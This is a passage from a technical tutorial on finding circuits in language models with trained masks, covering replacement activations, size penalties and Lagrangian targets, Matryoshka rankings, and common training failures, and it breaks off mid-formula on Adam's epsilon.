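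They first removed single attention heads and MLP blocks from GPT-2 Small on IOI. For the median component, the loss with the optimal constant was 11% of the loss with zero, 18% of the loss with resampling, 33% of the loss with the mean and 89% of the loss with counterfactual activations. Component rankings from optimal constants and counterfactual activations had a rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.59 for zeros and counterfactual activations. A trained constant could therefore replace counterfactual activations on tasks where no natural paired prompt exists.

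The advantage of trained constants was larger for whole circuits. At 1,000 edges on IOI, circuits with trained constants had a KL divergence 32% lower than those with counterfactual activations, 62% lower than with means and 88% lower than with resampled activations.

Given the proof, trained constants should beat means and resampling if they are optimised well, so the 62% and 88% show only by how much. Only the comparison with counterfactuals had an uncertain outcome. A lower loss also doesn't necessarily mean a better account of the model, because the constants give the optimiser a second set of values to adjust. In the single-component tests, each token position had its own constant, which comes to 18,432 numbers per position for all the heads and MLP blocks in GPT-2 Small.

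A constant can't provide the answer to a particular prompt, but it can replace computation that every prompt needs. If the constants raise the scores of all names, the circuit can leave out the parts of the model that normally do so. If nearly all the prompts have the same answer, a constant can supply it, so the prompts need varied answers. Li and Janson concede that their method may bring out mechanisms that the model doesn't normally use for the task. They think a model is unlikely to have many of these on a complex task, since unused duplicates would waste capacity, but the backup name movers in GPT-2 Small are a reason to be less sure of this.

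Li and Janson also compared learned circuits with the IOI circuit that Wang and colleagues had found by hand. Learned circuits with fewer edges had 84% to 85% lower loss than the manual one under the other replacements, but with trained constants the best circuit of the same size had only 29% lower loss. They take the smaller gap as support for their method, because the manual circuit rests on a detailed understanding of the model and should score well. But the gap would also shrink if the constants made up for whatever a circuit lacks, since good and mediocre circuits would then score more alike.

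Mueller and colleagues got a different result in MIB. They used edge attribution patching to find circuits with three kinds of replacement, then tested all the circuits with counterfactual activations. In the table, the first three columns show the average distance from the model's behaviour across circuit sizes, so lower is better:

| Replacement during the search | GPT-2 Small, IOI | Qwen-2.5, IOI | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice | Known circuit (higher is better) |
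|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Mean | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.78 |
| Optimal constant | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.77 |

Counterfactual activations did best in the first three columns, as Mueller and colleagues expected, because the test used the same replacement as the search. The last column measures how well each method ranks the edges of a known IOI circuit above other edges, in a small model they trained to contain that circuit. This measure doesn't depend on a replacement at test time, and the two kinds of constant did slightly better on it, though in only one model. To save compute, MIB trained its constants separately from any mask, so it didn't test the method that produced Li and Janson's results.

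### Circuits that have to run alone

Yu and colleagues want a stricter test than any of these. They argue that a circuit is rarely worth finding unless it can do the task by itself, with every removed part set to zero. They call such a circuit a *sheaf*, a set of edges and weights that preserves the model's behaviour when run alone.

They object to other replacements mainly because a "removed" part still helps the model do the task. They measured the cosine similarity between what each edge carries on the original prompt and after the replacement. On IOI, it was 0.996 for counterfactual activations and 0.943 for means, but 0.597 when the replacement came from an unrelated sentence.

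However, a high similarity doesn't show that the replacement gives away the answer. The two prompts in a counterfactual pair differ by a word or so, and in a model that processes text from left to right, all activations before the changed word are identical. The information about the answer can lie entirely in the small part that differs, as it does with the "Sally" prompt. The removed parts still do the rest of the work, such as keeping track of which names are available. Whether a circuit should have to do that work too depends on what the circuit is meant to explain.

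Yu and colleagues also show that circuits from other methods do badly on their test, with ACDC's reaching only 51.6% accuracy on IOI. But their version of ACDC had searched with replacements other than zeros, so this is the same mismatch as in MIB, except that here it favors their method. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* ran ACDC with zeros during the search as well, and its IOI circuits then averaged 87.5% accuracy. So greedy search can find circuits that run alone, but these had 2,195 edges, about six times the 353 found when ACDC used counterfactual activations at the same threshold.

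Circuits that run alone save memory and may also combine well. Yu and colleagues joined pairs of circuits for six grammatical tasks by keeping every part that belonged to either circuit, and the combined circuits scored between 80% and 100% on each task.

The argument against replacing removed parts with zeros is that trained models have rarely, if ever, had to work with them. Setting a head to zero removes its information about the prompt and also the average output that later layers may rely on, so it spoofs those layers as well as deleting information. The mask may therefore keep an edge only because it supplies a constant. The first version of the DiscoGP paper reports that its IOI circuit contained every MLP block and more early heads than the manual circuit. Yu and colleagues conclude that earlier work had overlooked essential parts. That may be right, but these parts could also be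 providing general-purpose output that mean or counterfactual activations would have supplied.

The DiscoGP paper rejects the complaint that replacing removed parts with zeros pushes the model too far from its normal activations. It attributes the noisy results Wang and colleagues got from zeros to a weakness in how they found their circuit. DiscoGP's success shows that the noise isn't inevitable, because a mask trained with zeros can find a circuit that tolerates them. It doesn't show that the circuit works the same way inside the full model, where those zeros never occur.

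In some models, zero is the natural replacement. Conmy and colleagues found that ACDC recovered the circuits of two Tracr models perfectly when it replaced removed activations with zeros, but did poorly when it used activations from other inputs. This is probably because a compiled component outputs zeros when it has no information to pass on. Li and Janson note that training with dropout can also teach a model to treat zero as a missing value. But such training encourages the model to spread each computation over many parts, which makes circuits harder to find.

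DiscoGP's loss doesn't require replacing removed parts with zeros. With means instead, the IOI circuit still scored 100%, and its KL divergence over the candidate answers fell from 0.020 to 0.014, but the circuit had slightly more weights and edges.

### Which choices fit which question

| Question | Target | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Why does the model give this output, including its errors and doubts? | KL over the whole vocabulary | Counterfactual |
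| How does it choose between two particular answers? | The model's logit difference, or KL over the two answers | Counterfactual that changes only what decides between them |
| Which parts matter on a task with no natural paired prompt? | KL over the whole vocabulary | Mean over the task's prompts, or a trained constant |
| Can part of the model take over the task by itself? | The model's top answer | Zero |
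| Does any part of the model have the ability to do the task? | Correct labels | Zero |

The complement term is worth adding when removing the circuit should also disable a behaviour, provided that the loss protects the model's other abilities. Trained constants are safest with KL. With correct labels, training can improve on the model both by dropping the parts that cause its mistakes and by supplying fixed signals that it never produces, which would make a high score hard to trace to anything the model does.

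## Setting the size of the circuit

The number of parts a mask keeps depends on how strongly training pushes it to remove them. With the same training target and choice of replacement, the circuit can range from nearly the whole model under weak pressure to almost nothing under strong pressure.

### The sparsity-faithfulness curve

A circuit with all the edges is the full model, so its KL divergence is zero. The divergence grows as training removes edges, and plotting it against size gives a curve. Here is an invented one for GPT-2 Small:

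| Edges kept | 50 | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsity | 99.85% | 99.69% | 99.38% | 98.77% | 97.54% |
| KL from the model | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Researchers who report only the middle column don't show that doubling the number of edges would halve the divergence. Sparsity percentages also make very different circuits look alike. The first and last columns differ by only about two percentage points in sparsity, but the last circuit has 16 times as many edges as the first.

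A single size is also a poor basis for comparing methods. *IBCircuit* (2026), which trains circuits with a penalty based on mutual information, compares its objective with that of subnetwork probing. The two performed about equally well on circuits of fewer than 20 nodes, but subnetwork probing's objective was much worse at every larger size. In *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026), which ranks learned features, the standard methods differed at small sizes and converged at around 400 features.

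Mueller and colleagues therefore score a method over the whole curve. They measure faithfulness *f* at ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the edges, and use the results to estimate two areas:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad\qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \big|1 - f(C_k)\big|\,dk$$

Here *k* is the share of edges kept. CPR (circuit performance ratio) is higher for circuits that do the task well, and CMD (circuit-model distance) is zero for circuits that match the model at every size.

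Both areas depend mostly on large circuits, because only a hundredth of the range of *k* lies below 1%. Suppose one method finds a perfectly faithful circuit with 0.1% of the edges, while another method's circuits have a faithfulness of 0 up to 5% of the edges and 1 from 10% onwards. Their CPRs are 0.999 and 0.925, although only the first method found a small circuit. Arora and colleagues criticise CPR for this. They add that the logit difference has no upper limit, so a very high value at one size can make up for failures at others. Their alternative, compactness, averages accuracy over a logarithmic scale of sizes. If accuracy follows the same pattern as faithfulness, the two methods have compactness scores of 1.00 and 0.38.

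*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) points out another weakness of CMD. Some methods rank parts by the absolute size of their effect, so parts that work against the right answer enter the circuit early and lower its faithfulness. A method can then get a bad score for correctly identifying these parts.

### A fixed penalty with a schedule

The simplest way to control size is to fix λ, the penalty for each part kept. Training then tends to stop where one more edge would lower the behaviour loss by about λ. On the invented curve, a λ of 0.001 gives 200 edges, with a behaviour loss of 0.20 and a penalty of 0.20, for a total loss of 0.40. Circuits of 100 and 400 edges would both have a total loss of 0.50. To get a circuit of 100 edges, λ has to be four times as large, or 0.004.

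In subnetwork probing, Cao and colleagues keep the penalty weight λ at zero for the first quarter of training, raise it linearly to its maximum over the next half, and hold it there for the last quarter. They say only that this improves the search. It probably helps because a full penalty from the first step would push every switch towards zero before training on the behaviour loss had separated the useful parts from the rest. The constant final stage gives the switches time to settle. To find the smallest subnetworks, Cao and colleagues tried maximum values of 1, 5, 25 and 125, and kept the largest value that met their accuracy limit.

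Some recent methods still use a fixed λ. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* multiplies the size penalty by λ and the other losses by 1 − λ. A fivefold increase in λ, from 0.1 to 0.5, therefore makes the size penalty's weight relative to the other losses nine times as large.

The main drawback is that the user can't predict what size a given λ will produce. Wang, Wohlwend and Lei (2019), in *Structured Pruning of Large Language Models*, found that the same λ could lead to very different sizes after a slight change in the learning rate or the pruning schedule. Gallego-Posada, Ramirez and colleagues (2022), in *Controlled Sparsity via Constrained Optimization*, pruned an image classifier while training it. The network kept over 80% of its gates as λ rose by several orders of magnitude, and then the share suddenly dropped below 40%.

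Some sizes may be impossible to get with any λ. Suppose the best circuits of 10, 20 and 30 edges have behaviour losses of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.2. The 20-edge circuit beats the 10-edge one only if λ is below 0.02, and it beats the 30-edge one only if λ is above 0.06. No value satisfies both conditions, so the best size jumps from 30 edges to 10 as λ rises past 0.04. This can happen when a group of edges is useful only as a whole, such as a route through several heads.

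### A target sparsity held by a Lagrangian term

Instead of choosing λ, the user can choose a size and let training adjust the penalty. Bhaskar and colleagues do this in Edge Pruning with a term adapted from Wang, Wohlwend and Lei:

$$\mathcal{L}_s = \lambda_1 (t - s) + \lambda_2 (t - s)^2$$

Here *t* is the target sparsity and *s* is the mask's current sparsity. Training also adjusts the weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, called Lagrange multipliers. Gradient descent updates the mask, and the term pushes it towards higher sparsity with a strength of $\lambda_1 + 2\lambda_2(t-s)$.

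The multipliers have to change by gradient *ascent*. While the mask is too dense, *t* − *s* is positive, so gradient descent would lower the loss by reducing the multipliers. They would eventually become negative, and the penalty would turn into a reward for keeping edges. Gradient ascent raises them instead, so the penalty's weight grows for as long as the mask is too dense.

The gradient for $\lambda_1$ is the gap *t* − *s*. With a gap of 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.8, plain gradient ascent adds 0.08 to $\lambda_1$ at every step. If the mask becomes too sparse, the gap turns negative and $\lambda_1$ falls. The gradient for $\lambda_2$ is a square, so $\lambda_2$ never falls. Both multipliers stop changing only when *s* equals *t*.

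The squared part can allow a circuit size that no fixed λ would produce. In the example with 10, 20 and 30 edges, suppose the target is 20 edges and the penalty is $\lambda_2$ times the squared difference between the circuit's edge count and the target. The 20-edge circuit has the lowest total loss when $\lambda_2$ is above 0.006.

With the squared part alone and a constant $\lambda_2$, the mask would settle short of its target, where the remaining pressure from the penalty balances the behaviour loss. The linear part closes this gap because $\lambda_1$ keeps growing until the mask reaches the target. Bhaskar and colleagues add that the linear part lets the mask overshoot the target, which rises during training, instead of always lagging behind it. But for the two Tracr programs, they kept $\lambda_1$ at zero and trained only $\lambda_2$.

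Some of their targets are above 1, which would mean removing more than 100% of the edges. They used targets of up to 1.1 for GPT-2 Small, 1.02 for the list-reversing program and 1.2 for CodeLlama-13B. Their runs usually end slightly below the target, and for very sparse circuits even a small shortfall matters. In CodeLlama-13B, a tenth of a percentage point is 3,873 edges, nearly four times the number in the whole instruction circuit. A target above 1 can never be reached, so the pressure to remove edges keeps growing until training ends.

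The disadvantage is that the user can no longer tell from such a target how large the circuit will be. The target only determines how hard training pushes, and the final size also depends on the number of steps and the multipliers' learning rate. Targets below 1 are more informative. With targets between 97% and 99%, 12 runs from different random starts ended at very similar sizes.

Multipliers can also remove too many gates. Gallego-Posada and colleagues set an upper limit on density, the share of gates that stay open, and let a multiplier grow while density is above the limit. The multiplier is still large when the network meets the limit, so it continues to remove gates that the limit would allow. To prevent this, they reset it to zero at that point. *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* (2024) also found that plain gradient ascent made networks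 too sparse, by amounts that varied greatly between layers. It replaces gradient ascent with a rule from control engineering that responds to both the current and the accumulated gap between the density and its target, and this reached the target density of 30%.

These experiments also trained the networks' weights, so circuit masks may overshoot by a different amount. Researchers still use the Lagrangian approach for frozen models. Huang and colleagues combine it with their deterministic masks and prove that, under certain assumptions, the final mask meets its size budget exactly.

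A penalty keeps an edge only if it lowers the behaviour loss by more than λ, while a size limit can keep any edge that helps at all, as long as there is room. If a task needs only 100 edges and the limit is 1,000, the other 900 may contribute almost nothing. De Cao and colleagues' DiffMask avoids this by limiting the error instead of the size.

### Learning all sizes at once

Penalties and targets give one circuit per training run. Matryoshka Attribution, the method by Arora and colleagues that leads the MIB leaderboard, trains a single ranking of the parts that gives a circuit of any size. Each of the *n* parts has a score $s_i$, which starts at zero. Every training step goes as follows:

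1. Draw a budget *k* at random between 1 and *n* − 1, and a pair of prompts.
2. Find the number $c_k$ for which the mask values $\sigma(s_i + c_k)$ add up to *k*.
3. Run the model with these mask values, blending original and counterfactual activations.
4. Compute the behaviour loss and update the scores by gradient descent.

The method needs no size penalty, because the mask's values always add up to the budget. It also doesn't need random noise in the switches or a straight-through estimator. After training, the user chooses a size and keeps that many of the highest-scoring parts.

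Take three parts, A, B and C, with scores of 2, 0 and −2:

| Budget | Shift $c_k$ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *k* = 1 | −1.11 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| *k* = 2 | 1.11 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.29 |

The sum of the mask values always rises with the shift, so the program can find the right shift by repeatedly halving an interval, even though no formula gives it directly. *VisionSelector* (2025), which uses the same kind of mask to choose image tokens, starts from a range that would be −12 to 12 for these scores. At the midpoint, 0, the mask sums to 1.5, which is too much for *k* = 1, so the search continues between −12 and 0. At −6 the sum is 0.02, which is too little, so the search continues between −6 and 0, and so on for 64 rounds. A mask over GPT-2 Small's edges needs a wider starting range, because 32,491 mask values near 0 can still add up to more than 1.

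The mask values here are far from 0 and 1, but training can move the scores further apart. With scores of 20, 0 and −20, every mask value would be within 0.0001 of 0 or 1.

A fixed budget makes the parts compete. Write $g_i$ for the slope of the loss with respect to part *i*'s mask value $m_i$. The gradient for its score is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_i} = m_i(1-m_i)\,\big(g_i - \bar g\big)$$

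where $\bar g$ is the average slope, with each part weighted by its own $m_i(1-m_i)$. In the example with *k* = 1, suppose the slopes are −1 for A, −3 for B and 0 for C. Opening A or B would lower the loss, but B would help more. The average is −1.77 and the gradients are 0.16, −0.23 and 0.07, so B's score rises and the other two fall. Parts whose mask values are already close to 0 or 1 hardly move, which focuses training on the parts near the cut-off for the current budget.

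Because all sizes share one ranking, each circuit contains every smaller one. The method is named after Matryoshka dolls, which nest in the same way. Using one ranking also reduces computation. For masks on heads and MLP blocks, Arora and colleagues usually trained eight or nine separate masks per task to cover the range of sizes, with 3,000 steps each. The Matryoshka ranking took 500 steps, and they estimate that it reduced computation overall by a factor of about 50.

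The ranking can miss good circuits if the best small circuit isn't part of the best large one. Suppose A alone is a rough shortcut with a loss of 0.4, and adding B or C doesn't help. B and C together do the task perfectly, with a loss of 0, but either alone has a loss of 1. No ranking can give both the best single part, A, and the best pair, B and C. Putting A first gives a loss of 0.4 for both one and two parts, while putting B first and C second gives losses of 1 and 0. If training draws both budgets equally often, A comes first because its average loss is lower (0.4 against 0.5), and the ranking's two-part circuit has a loss of 0.4 instead of 0. If more than 60% of the draws were for two parts, B and C would come first.

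Arora and colleagues estimated how often this matters by checking whether separately trained masks are nested anyway. On average, the larger of two masks contained 97% of the smaller one's parts for sigmoid masks with an L1 penalty, and 90% for hard concrete masks. The lowest figure for any model and task was 75%. Requiring nesting therefore seems to exclude few good circuits at this level. However, the test didn't cover edges, and a mask that keeps most of the model's parts will contain most of any smaller mask even if the two are unrelated.

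The distribution from which training draws the budget *k* also matters for small circuits. If the draw is uniform over the number of edges in GPT-2 Small, only 1% of training steps have a budget of 325 edges or fewer. A log-uniform distribution, which gives each doubling of size an equal chance, raises this to 56%. Arora and colleagues found that the log-uniform distribution gave slightly better compactness and a lower CPR, and they used the uniform one for their main results.

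### Rounding and measuring the curve again

Bhaskar and colleagues average all the mask values and use the result as the share to keep. They then search for a threshold that keeps this share, instead of rounding at a fixed threshold of 0.5. For example, the values 0.95, 0.45, 0.40, 0.15 and 0.05 average 0.4, so two of the five should stay. Any threshold between 0.40 and 0.45 keeps two, whereas 0.5 would keep only one. The thresholds they found usually fell between 0.2 and 0.8.

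A user can also move the threshold to get a circuit of an exact size, but a single mask isn't reliable across all sizes. Training optimised it for one size, so the order of the parts well above or below the threshold may mean little. When Arora and colleagues used masks trained at a single sparsity to rank parts, the resulting circuits were less compact than those from a simple gradient method.

Rounding the mask can change the circuit's behaviour, so the curve has to be measured again with the rounded mask. The circuit's size also has to be recounted, because in Edge Pruning an edge also disappears when the switch for its source component is off. With a penalty or a target size, each point on the curve needs its own training run, and ten points for GPT-2 Small take about seven and a half hours. With a Matryoshka ranking, ten points only require cutting the ranking at ten sizes. Spacing the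 sizes evenly on a logarithmic scale shows the most about small circuits.

The measurements should use prompts that weren't used to train the mask. Earlier work often tested circuits on the prompts used to find them, which can hide overfitting. For IOI, Bhaskar and colleagues used 200 prompts for training, 200 for validation and 36,084 for testing. Anyone who uses the curve to choose a size should choose it on the validation prompts and report the result on the test prompts. Otherwise, the circuit may look good partly because its errors happened to be low on the prompts used to choose it.

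### Choosing the final size

A common choice is the point where the curve bends and further removals start to do much more damage, but the bend can be an artifact of the axes. The invented curve at the start of this section seems to bend on ordinary axes but is a straight line on logarithmic ones. A sudden jump that appears on both kinds of axes is better evidence that the circuit has lost something essential.

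A stated tolerance is easier for others to check. *MechRL* (2026), which trains an agent to search for circuits, compares methods by the size of their circuits at a faithfulness of at least 0.9. If the aim is to match the model, faithfulness should also have an upper limit, such as 1.1, because a circuit can outperform the model on the task.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) combines several criteria to set the threshold for ACDC, and the same rule would work for masks. It first discards every circuit that is larger and has a higher KL divergence than some other circuit. The remaining circuits must keep at least 80% of the model's accuracy, have a KL divergence below 0.5 and fall within an expected range of sizes. Suitable limits depend on the task. On IOI, a limit of 0.5 would be loose, because choosing between the two names at random gives a KL divergence of about 0.69. A tolerance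 also doesn't guarantee a small circuit. For one of the smaller models, this rule selected a circuit with 32.9% of the edges.

If people are going to study every part of a circuit, they may have to set its size first. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* fixes the number of features before interpreting them because each explanation takes substantial resources. By accounting for how features interact, it matched the fidelity of an ordinary 75-feature circuit with 50 features.

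A circuit small enough to read may be too unfaithful to meet any reasonable tolerance. For example, the Greater-Than circuit that Bhaskar and colleagues drew has about 75 edges and a KL divergence of 0.40. A researcher can then study the small circuit and also report the smallest one that meets the tolerance. In a Matryoshka ranking, the larger circuit always contains the small one, so the curve shows how much faithfulness the unexplained parts add. If the masks were trained separately, the researcher first has to check how much the two circuits overlap, since the larger one may perform the task by a different mechanism.

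## How training goes wrong and how to notice

A failed run still produces a mask, which may be exactly the size the user asked for. Two checks before training catch many coding mistakes. With every switch open, the masked model should match the full model, with zero KL divergence. With every switch closed, it should give the same output as the counterfactual run. During training, it helps to plot the training loss next to the loss of the same mask after rounding, because several of the failures below show up as a gap between the two.

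### Masks that stop working after rounding

Suppose later components depend on a signal that either of two components, A and B, can supply. The behaviour loss is $(1 - m_A - m_B)^2$ when the two mask values add up to less than 1, and zero otherwise. An L1 penalty adds 0.2 times their sum. Both mask values start at 1 and always have the same gradient, so training lowers them together until each is at 0.45, where the behaviour loss is only 0.01. Rounding at 0.5 removes both components and raises the behaviour loss to 1. Rounding at 0.4 keeps both, which preserves the behaviour but uses twice as many components as necessary, and no threshold keeps exactly one because the two mask values are equal.

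The L1 penalty can't fix this, because two switches at 0.45 cost as much as one at 0.9 and one at 0. A common remedy is a further penalty on intermediate values:

$$\mu\,\big[\,m_A(1-m_A) + m_B(1-m_B)\,\big]$$

Each term is zero when the switch is at 0 or 1 and largest at 0.5. If small differences between batches move A to 0.47 and B to 0.43, the slope of this penalty is 0.06μ for A and 0.14μ for B, so the penalty pushes both down, but B harder. The behaviour loss then pushes both back up by the same amount, so A rises, B falls, and the gap grows. If the two values were exactly equal, the penalty would never separate them.

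Huang and colleagues use a penalty of this kind in their deterministic pruning method. In *S3martCirc*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2027) use one to find circuits. They give each attention head or neuron three coefficients, which should add up to 1: the probabilities that it is unimportant, that it mainly passes information on, and that it transforms information. For each coefficient *v*, the loss includes $\tfrac{1}{2}v(1-v)$. The slope of this term is at most half that of their size penalty, so the term alone can't keep a useless component open.

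Another reason S3martCirc needs coefficients close to 0 or 1 is that rounding them is then less likely to change whether a component counts as important. Suppose a component's coefficients are 0.4 for unimportant and 0.3 for each of the two roles. During training, the component counts as important because the two roles add up to 0.6. But rounding sets the largest coefficient to 1 and the others to 0, which makes the component unimportant.

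It isn't clear how much the penalty contributes to the method's results. In one test, GPT-2 had to predict the last letter of a three-letter acronym. Removing S3martCirc's circuit lowered accuracy by 97.5%, compared with 54.7% for the next best method. Zheng and colleagues attribute the advantage over other learned masks to the two roles, which those masks lack.

Such a penalty can also do harm if it starts too early. It pushes every switch towards the nearer end, so a useful part's switch at 0.4 may close before the behaviour loss has had time to open it. Starting with every switch fully open, as Huang and colleagues do, reduces this risk, and so does raising the penalty's weight gradually.

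Undecided switches, which UGS mostly avoids, are sometimes harmless. When Li and Janson included the undecided edges of their hard concrete masks, those with parameters between −1 and 0.5, performance generally didn't change, so most of those edges were probably undecided because they hardly mattered. The user can check this by rounding the mask at several thresholds and measuring the loss each time. The undecided parts are harmless if the loss stays flat, but if it jumps, some of them were working together, like A and B.

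### Random switches in training, fixed switches in use

Random switches can cause a similar gap even when every parameter is clearly positive or negative. Suppose a circuit of 1,000 edges in GPT-2 Small is trained with the usual hard concrete distribution, and each of the other 31,491 edges has a parameter of −3. Each of those edges has a non-zero switch in 20% of draws, so in a typical training step about 6,200 edges outside the circuit carry some of their original activation, six times as many as the circuit contains. Even at −6, about 380 do. The final mask closes them all, so the training loss is measured on a larger circuit than the one the user gets. The noise also partly closes edges in the circuit, so the final mask can perform better or worse than the training loss suggests.

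The simplest check is to run the fixed mask at regular intervals during training. If the gap between its results and those of the noisy training masks is large, training longer may help by moving the parameters further from zero. Huang and colleagues argue for removing the noise altogether. They pruned 20% of the attention heads and MLP channels in LLaMA-7B, a 2023 language model. Average accuracy on a set of standard tests was 59.95% with hard concrete masks and 61.74% with a deterministic version, compared with 65.96% for the unpruned model. In DeepSeekMoE-16B, where they pruned a different kind of unit, accuracy was 61.58% with hard concrete masks and 61.65% with the deterministic version.

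The deterministic version also included the penalty on intermediate values, so the noise may not explain the whole difference, and the second model showed hardly any difference. Letting mask values exceed 1 produced a larger gain in LLaMA-7B, to 63.92%, but this isn't suitable for circuit masks. The experiments also concern compression at 20% sparsity. Circuit masks remove a much larger share of the network, so noise can open many more closed switches, and the mismatch could matter more.

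Trained replacement constants can have the same problem. When an edge is half open, training favors a constant that works well when mixed with the edge's original activation, but that constant may work poorly once the edge is fully removed. Li and Janson therefore update a component's constant only through edges that are fully closed in the current draw. Before testing a finished circuit, they retrain its constants from scratch.

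### Switches that cannot reopen

Removing the noise also makes switches more likely to get stuck at 0. If a program clamps a parameter to the range from 0 to 1, a switch with a parameter of −0.1 has a mask value of exactly 0. A small change in the parameter doesn't change the mask value, so the parameter gets no gradient from the behaviour loss, even if the circuit has come to need that part. In a deterministic mask, the switch then stays at 0 for the rest of training.

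A hard concrete switch can reopen when a draw falls between 0 and 1, but with a parameter of −10 this happens only about once in 4,600 draws. In a run of 3,000 steps, the switch will probably get at most one chance to reopen. At a learning rate of 0.8, Adam can move a parameter by 10 in about a dozen steps.

When switches get stuck closed, the behaviour loss usually rises as the size penalty increases and then stays high. To test for this, a user can save the mask, set the size penalty to zero and continue training for a few hundred steps. If the loss stays high and the closed switches don't move, they are stuck.

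Huang and colleagues handle this with a straight-through estimator for the clamp. The forward pass still uses exactly 0, but the backward pass ignores the clamp, so the behaviour loss can push the parameter up again. Limiting the parameters to a narrow range, as in the masks for weight-sparse transformers, keeps them from drifting too far. Delaying the size penalty, as in subnetwork probing, should also help.

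### Sparsity that stalls, and penalties that remove everything

Bhaskar and colleagues added node switches to Edge Pruning because sparsity stalled when training had to turn off a useless component's edges one at a time. On a plot, the stall appears as sparsity flattening while the target continues to rise. Edge Pruning often uses targets that no mask can reach, so a gap between sparsity and its target isn't by itself a sign of failure.

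Li and Janson get a similar effect without extra switches by changing the penalty. For each of the two components that an edge connects, they add

$$\gamma\lambda\,\operatorname{sech}^2(2f)$$

to the edge's usual penalty of λ, where *f* is the expected share of that component's edges still in the circuit. The function sech² is 1 at zero and falls towards 0 as its input grows. They generally set γ to 0.5. If a component has almost no edges left, each of them costs an extra 50%. If it has half of them left, the extra cost is 21%, and if it has them all, 3.5%. The penalty therefore finishes off components that have already lost most of their connections.

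Bhaskar and colleagues don't give figures for how much the node switches helped. Li and Janson compared their own hard concrete edge masks with Edge Pruning on IOI and Greater-Than and found that Edge Pruning's additional features gave it no advantage. Node switches therefore work, but they are probably not the only solution.

The opposite failure is a penalty that is too weak for most of the run and then removes nearly everything. As Edge Pruning's runs on the list-reversing Tracr program showed, a setting between these extremes can be hard to find. This table compares the settings that finally worked with those for the other runs:

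| | Letter-counting program | List-reversing program | GPT-2 Small | CodeLlama-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 720 | 6,000 | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| Steps over which the target rises | 640 | 5,900 | 2,500 | 5,500 |
| Learning rate, masks | 1 | 0.03 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Learning rate, multipliers | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

If the multipliers grow too slowly, training ends before the pressure is high enough to remove anything, but if they grow too quickly, the pressure is already too high by the time the mask responds. In the list-reversing run, the target rose at about one-eighth the rate used in the letter-counting run, which gave the mask time to respond to each increase. The learning rate also rose gradually over the first 1,500 steps.

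This is only one small program, and the multipliers' learning rate varies by a factor of 8,000 across the table, so there is no reason to expect one setting to work everywhere. Slowing the run down is a sensible first response to a sudden collapse because it doesn't require knowing the right penalty in advance.

An empty mask can also be a correct result, as it was in circuit probing when the model didn't compute the proposed variable. The user can distinguish this from a collapse by repeating the run with a much weaker penalty. If the behaviour loss is still no lower than the empty circuit's, there may be no circuit to find, or the training target may be wrong.

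### Kept edges that lead nowhere

Daniels and colleagues chose their rounding threshold to reach a target sparsity, which they note doesn't guarantee a path from the input to the output. Their circuits still worked after rounding. At predicting the first value of a resumed sequence, the circuit trained for that task had a squared error of 0.01, compared with 0.002 for the full model and 0.32 for the circuit trained on the second value.

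Rounding can break a path that worked in the soft mask. If a signal passes through three edges with mask values of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.9, rounding at 0.5 removes the middle edge, and the other two stay in the circuit but no longer carry the signal through. If this happens to every path and removed edges carry counterfactual activations, the circuit gives exactly the same output as the counterfactual run. A user who sees this should check for broken paths before concluding that the circuit has the wrong components.

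Training can also leave behind edges that lie on no open path. Only the size penalty acts on these edges, so it should eventually close them. If many remain, the run may have been too short, or the target size may have allowed edges that do nothing.

Disconnected edges can be found by searching forwards from the input and backwards from the output, then keeping only the edges that both searches reach. Li and Janson do this during training as well, closing disconnected edges in every random circuit before they run it. Zheng and colleagues apply a similar rule to the components that each method selects, and count only the connected ones as the circuit. Their results table has empty cells where a method's selection contained no connected circuit. Without the rule, those methods would have reported circuits of normal size.

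### Masks that fit only their training prompts

Bhaskar and colleagues trained edge masks on only 50 prompts for the single-template version of IOI. With tens of thousands of switches and so few prompts, a mask could fit details of those prompts that are irrelevant to the task.

The results for the version with 30 templates suggest that this problem is modest. Increasing the number of training prompts from 200 to 100,000 lowered the KL divergence on separate test prompts by only a fifth. However, the test prompts came from the same 30 templates, so these figures don't show how the circuits would perform on sentences with a different structure.

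Using a single template can hide a serious mistake. Suppose every prompt has the form "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", with only the names changed. The right answer is always the first name, so a circuit that copies the first name without detecting which name occurs twice gets every prompt right, including test prompts with new names. It fails if the sentence begins "When John and Mary" instead. A random split of the prompts can't reveal this, so the test set should include templates that training never used, and the order of the names should vary.

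The results of Daniels and colleagues need this kind of check. They trained their masks on prompts in which the same five number sequences always came in the same order, although the starting values varied. They say further experiments should use more arrangements and separate training and test sets. Their two circuits had no edges in common, but it is unclear whether this would hold for other arrangements.

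The type of training text can also matter. When Huang and colleagues trained pruning masks on instructions and answers instead of educational web pages, average accuracy on their tests at 20% sparsity fell slightly, by 0.5 points for LLaMA-7B and 0.9 points for DeepSeekMoE-16B.

### Learning rates, dropout and Adam's epsilon

A learning rate that works for training a network can be too low for training a mask. Daniels and colleagues trained their transformer at a rate of about 0.000016. At that rate, Adam would move a switch's parameter by only about 0.05 in 3,000 steps, and almost every switch would end where it began. Edge Pruning uses rates close to 1 in most runs. Li and Janson use rates between 0.01 and 0.15 on GPT-2 Small, but train for 10,000 batches. If the rate is too low, a histogram of the parameters will show them still bunched around their starting value.

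Dropout should be off, as in Edge Pruning. Otherwise the full model and the masked model can differ even when every switch is open, which makes the KL divergence greater than zero before training has removed anything. The first check at the start of this section would detect this.

Very fine masks may also need a change to Adam itself. Adam divides each parameter's average gradient by a measure of its recent size plus a small constant, epsilon. On the first step, a parameter with gradient *g* moves by

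$$\eta \cdot \frac{g}{|g| + \epsilon}$$

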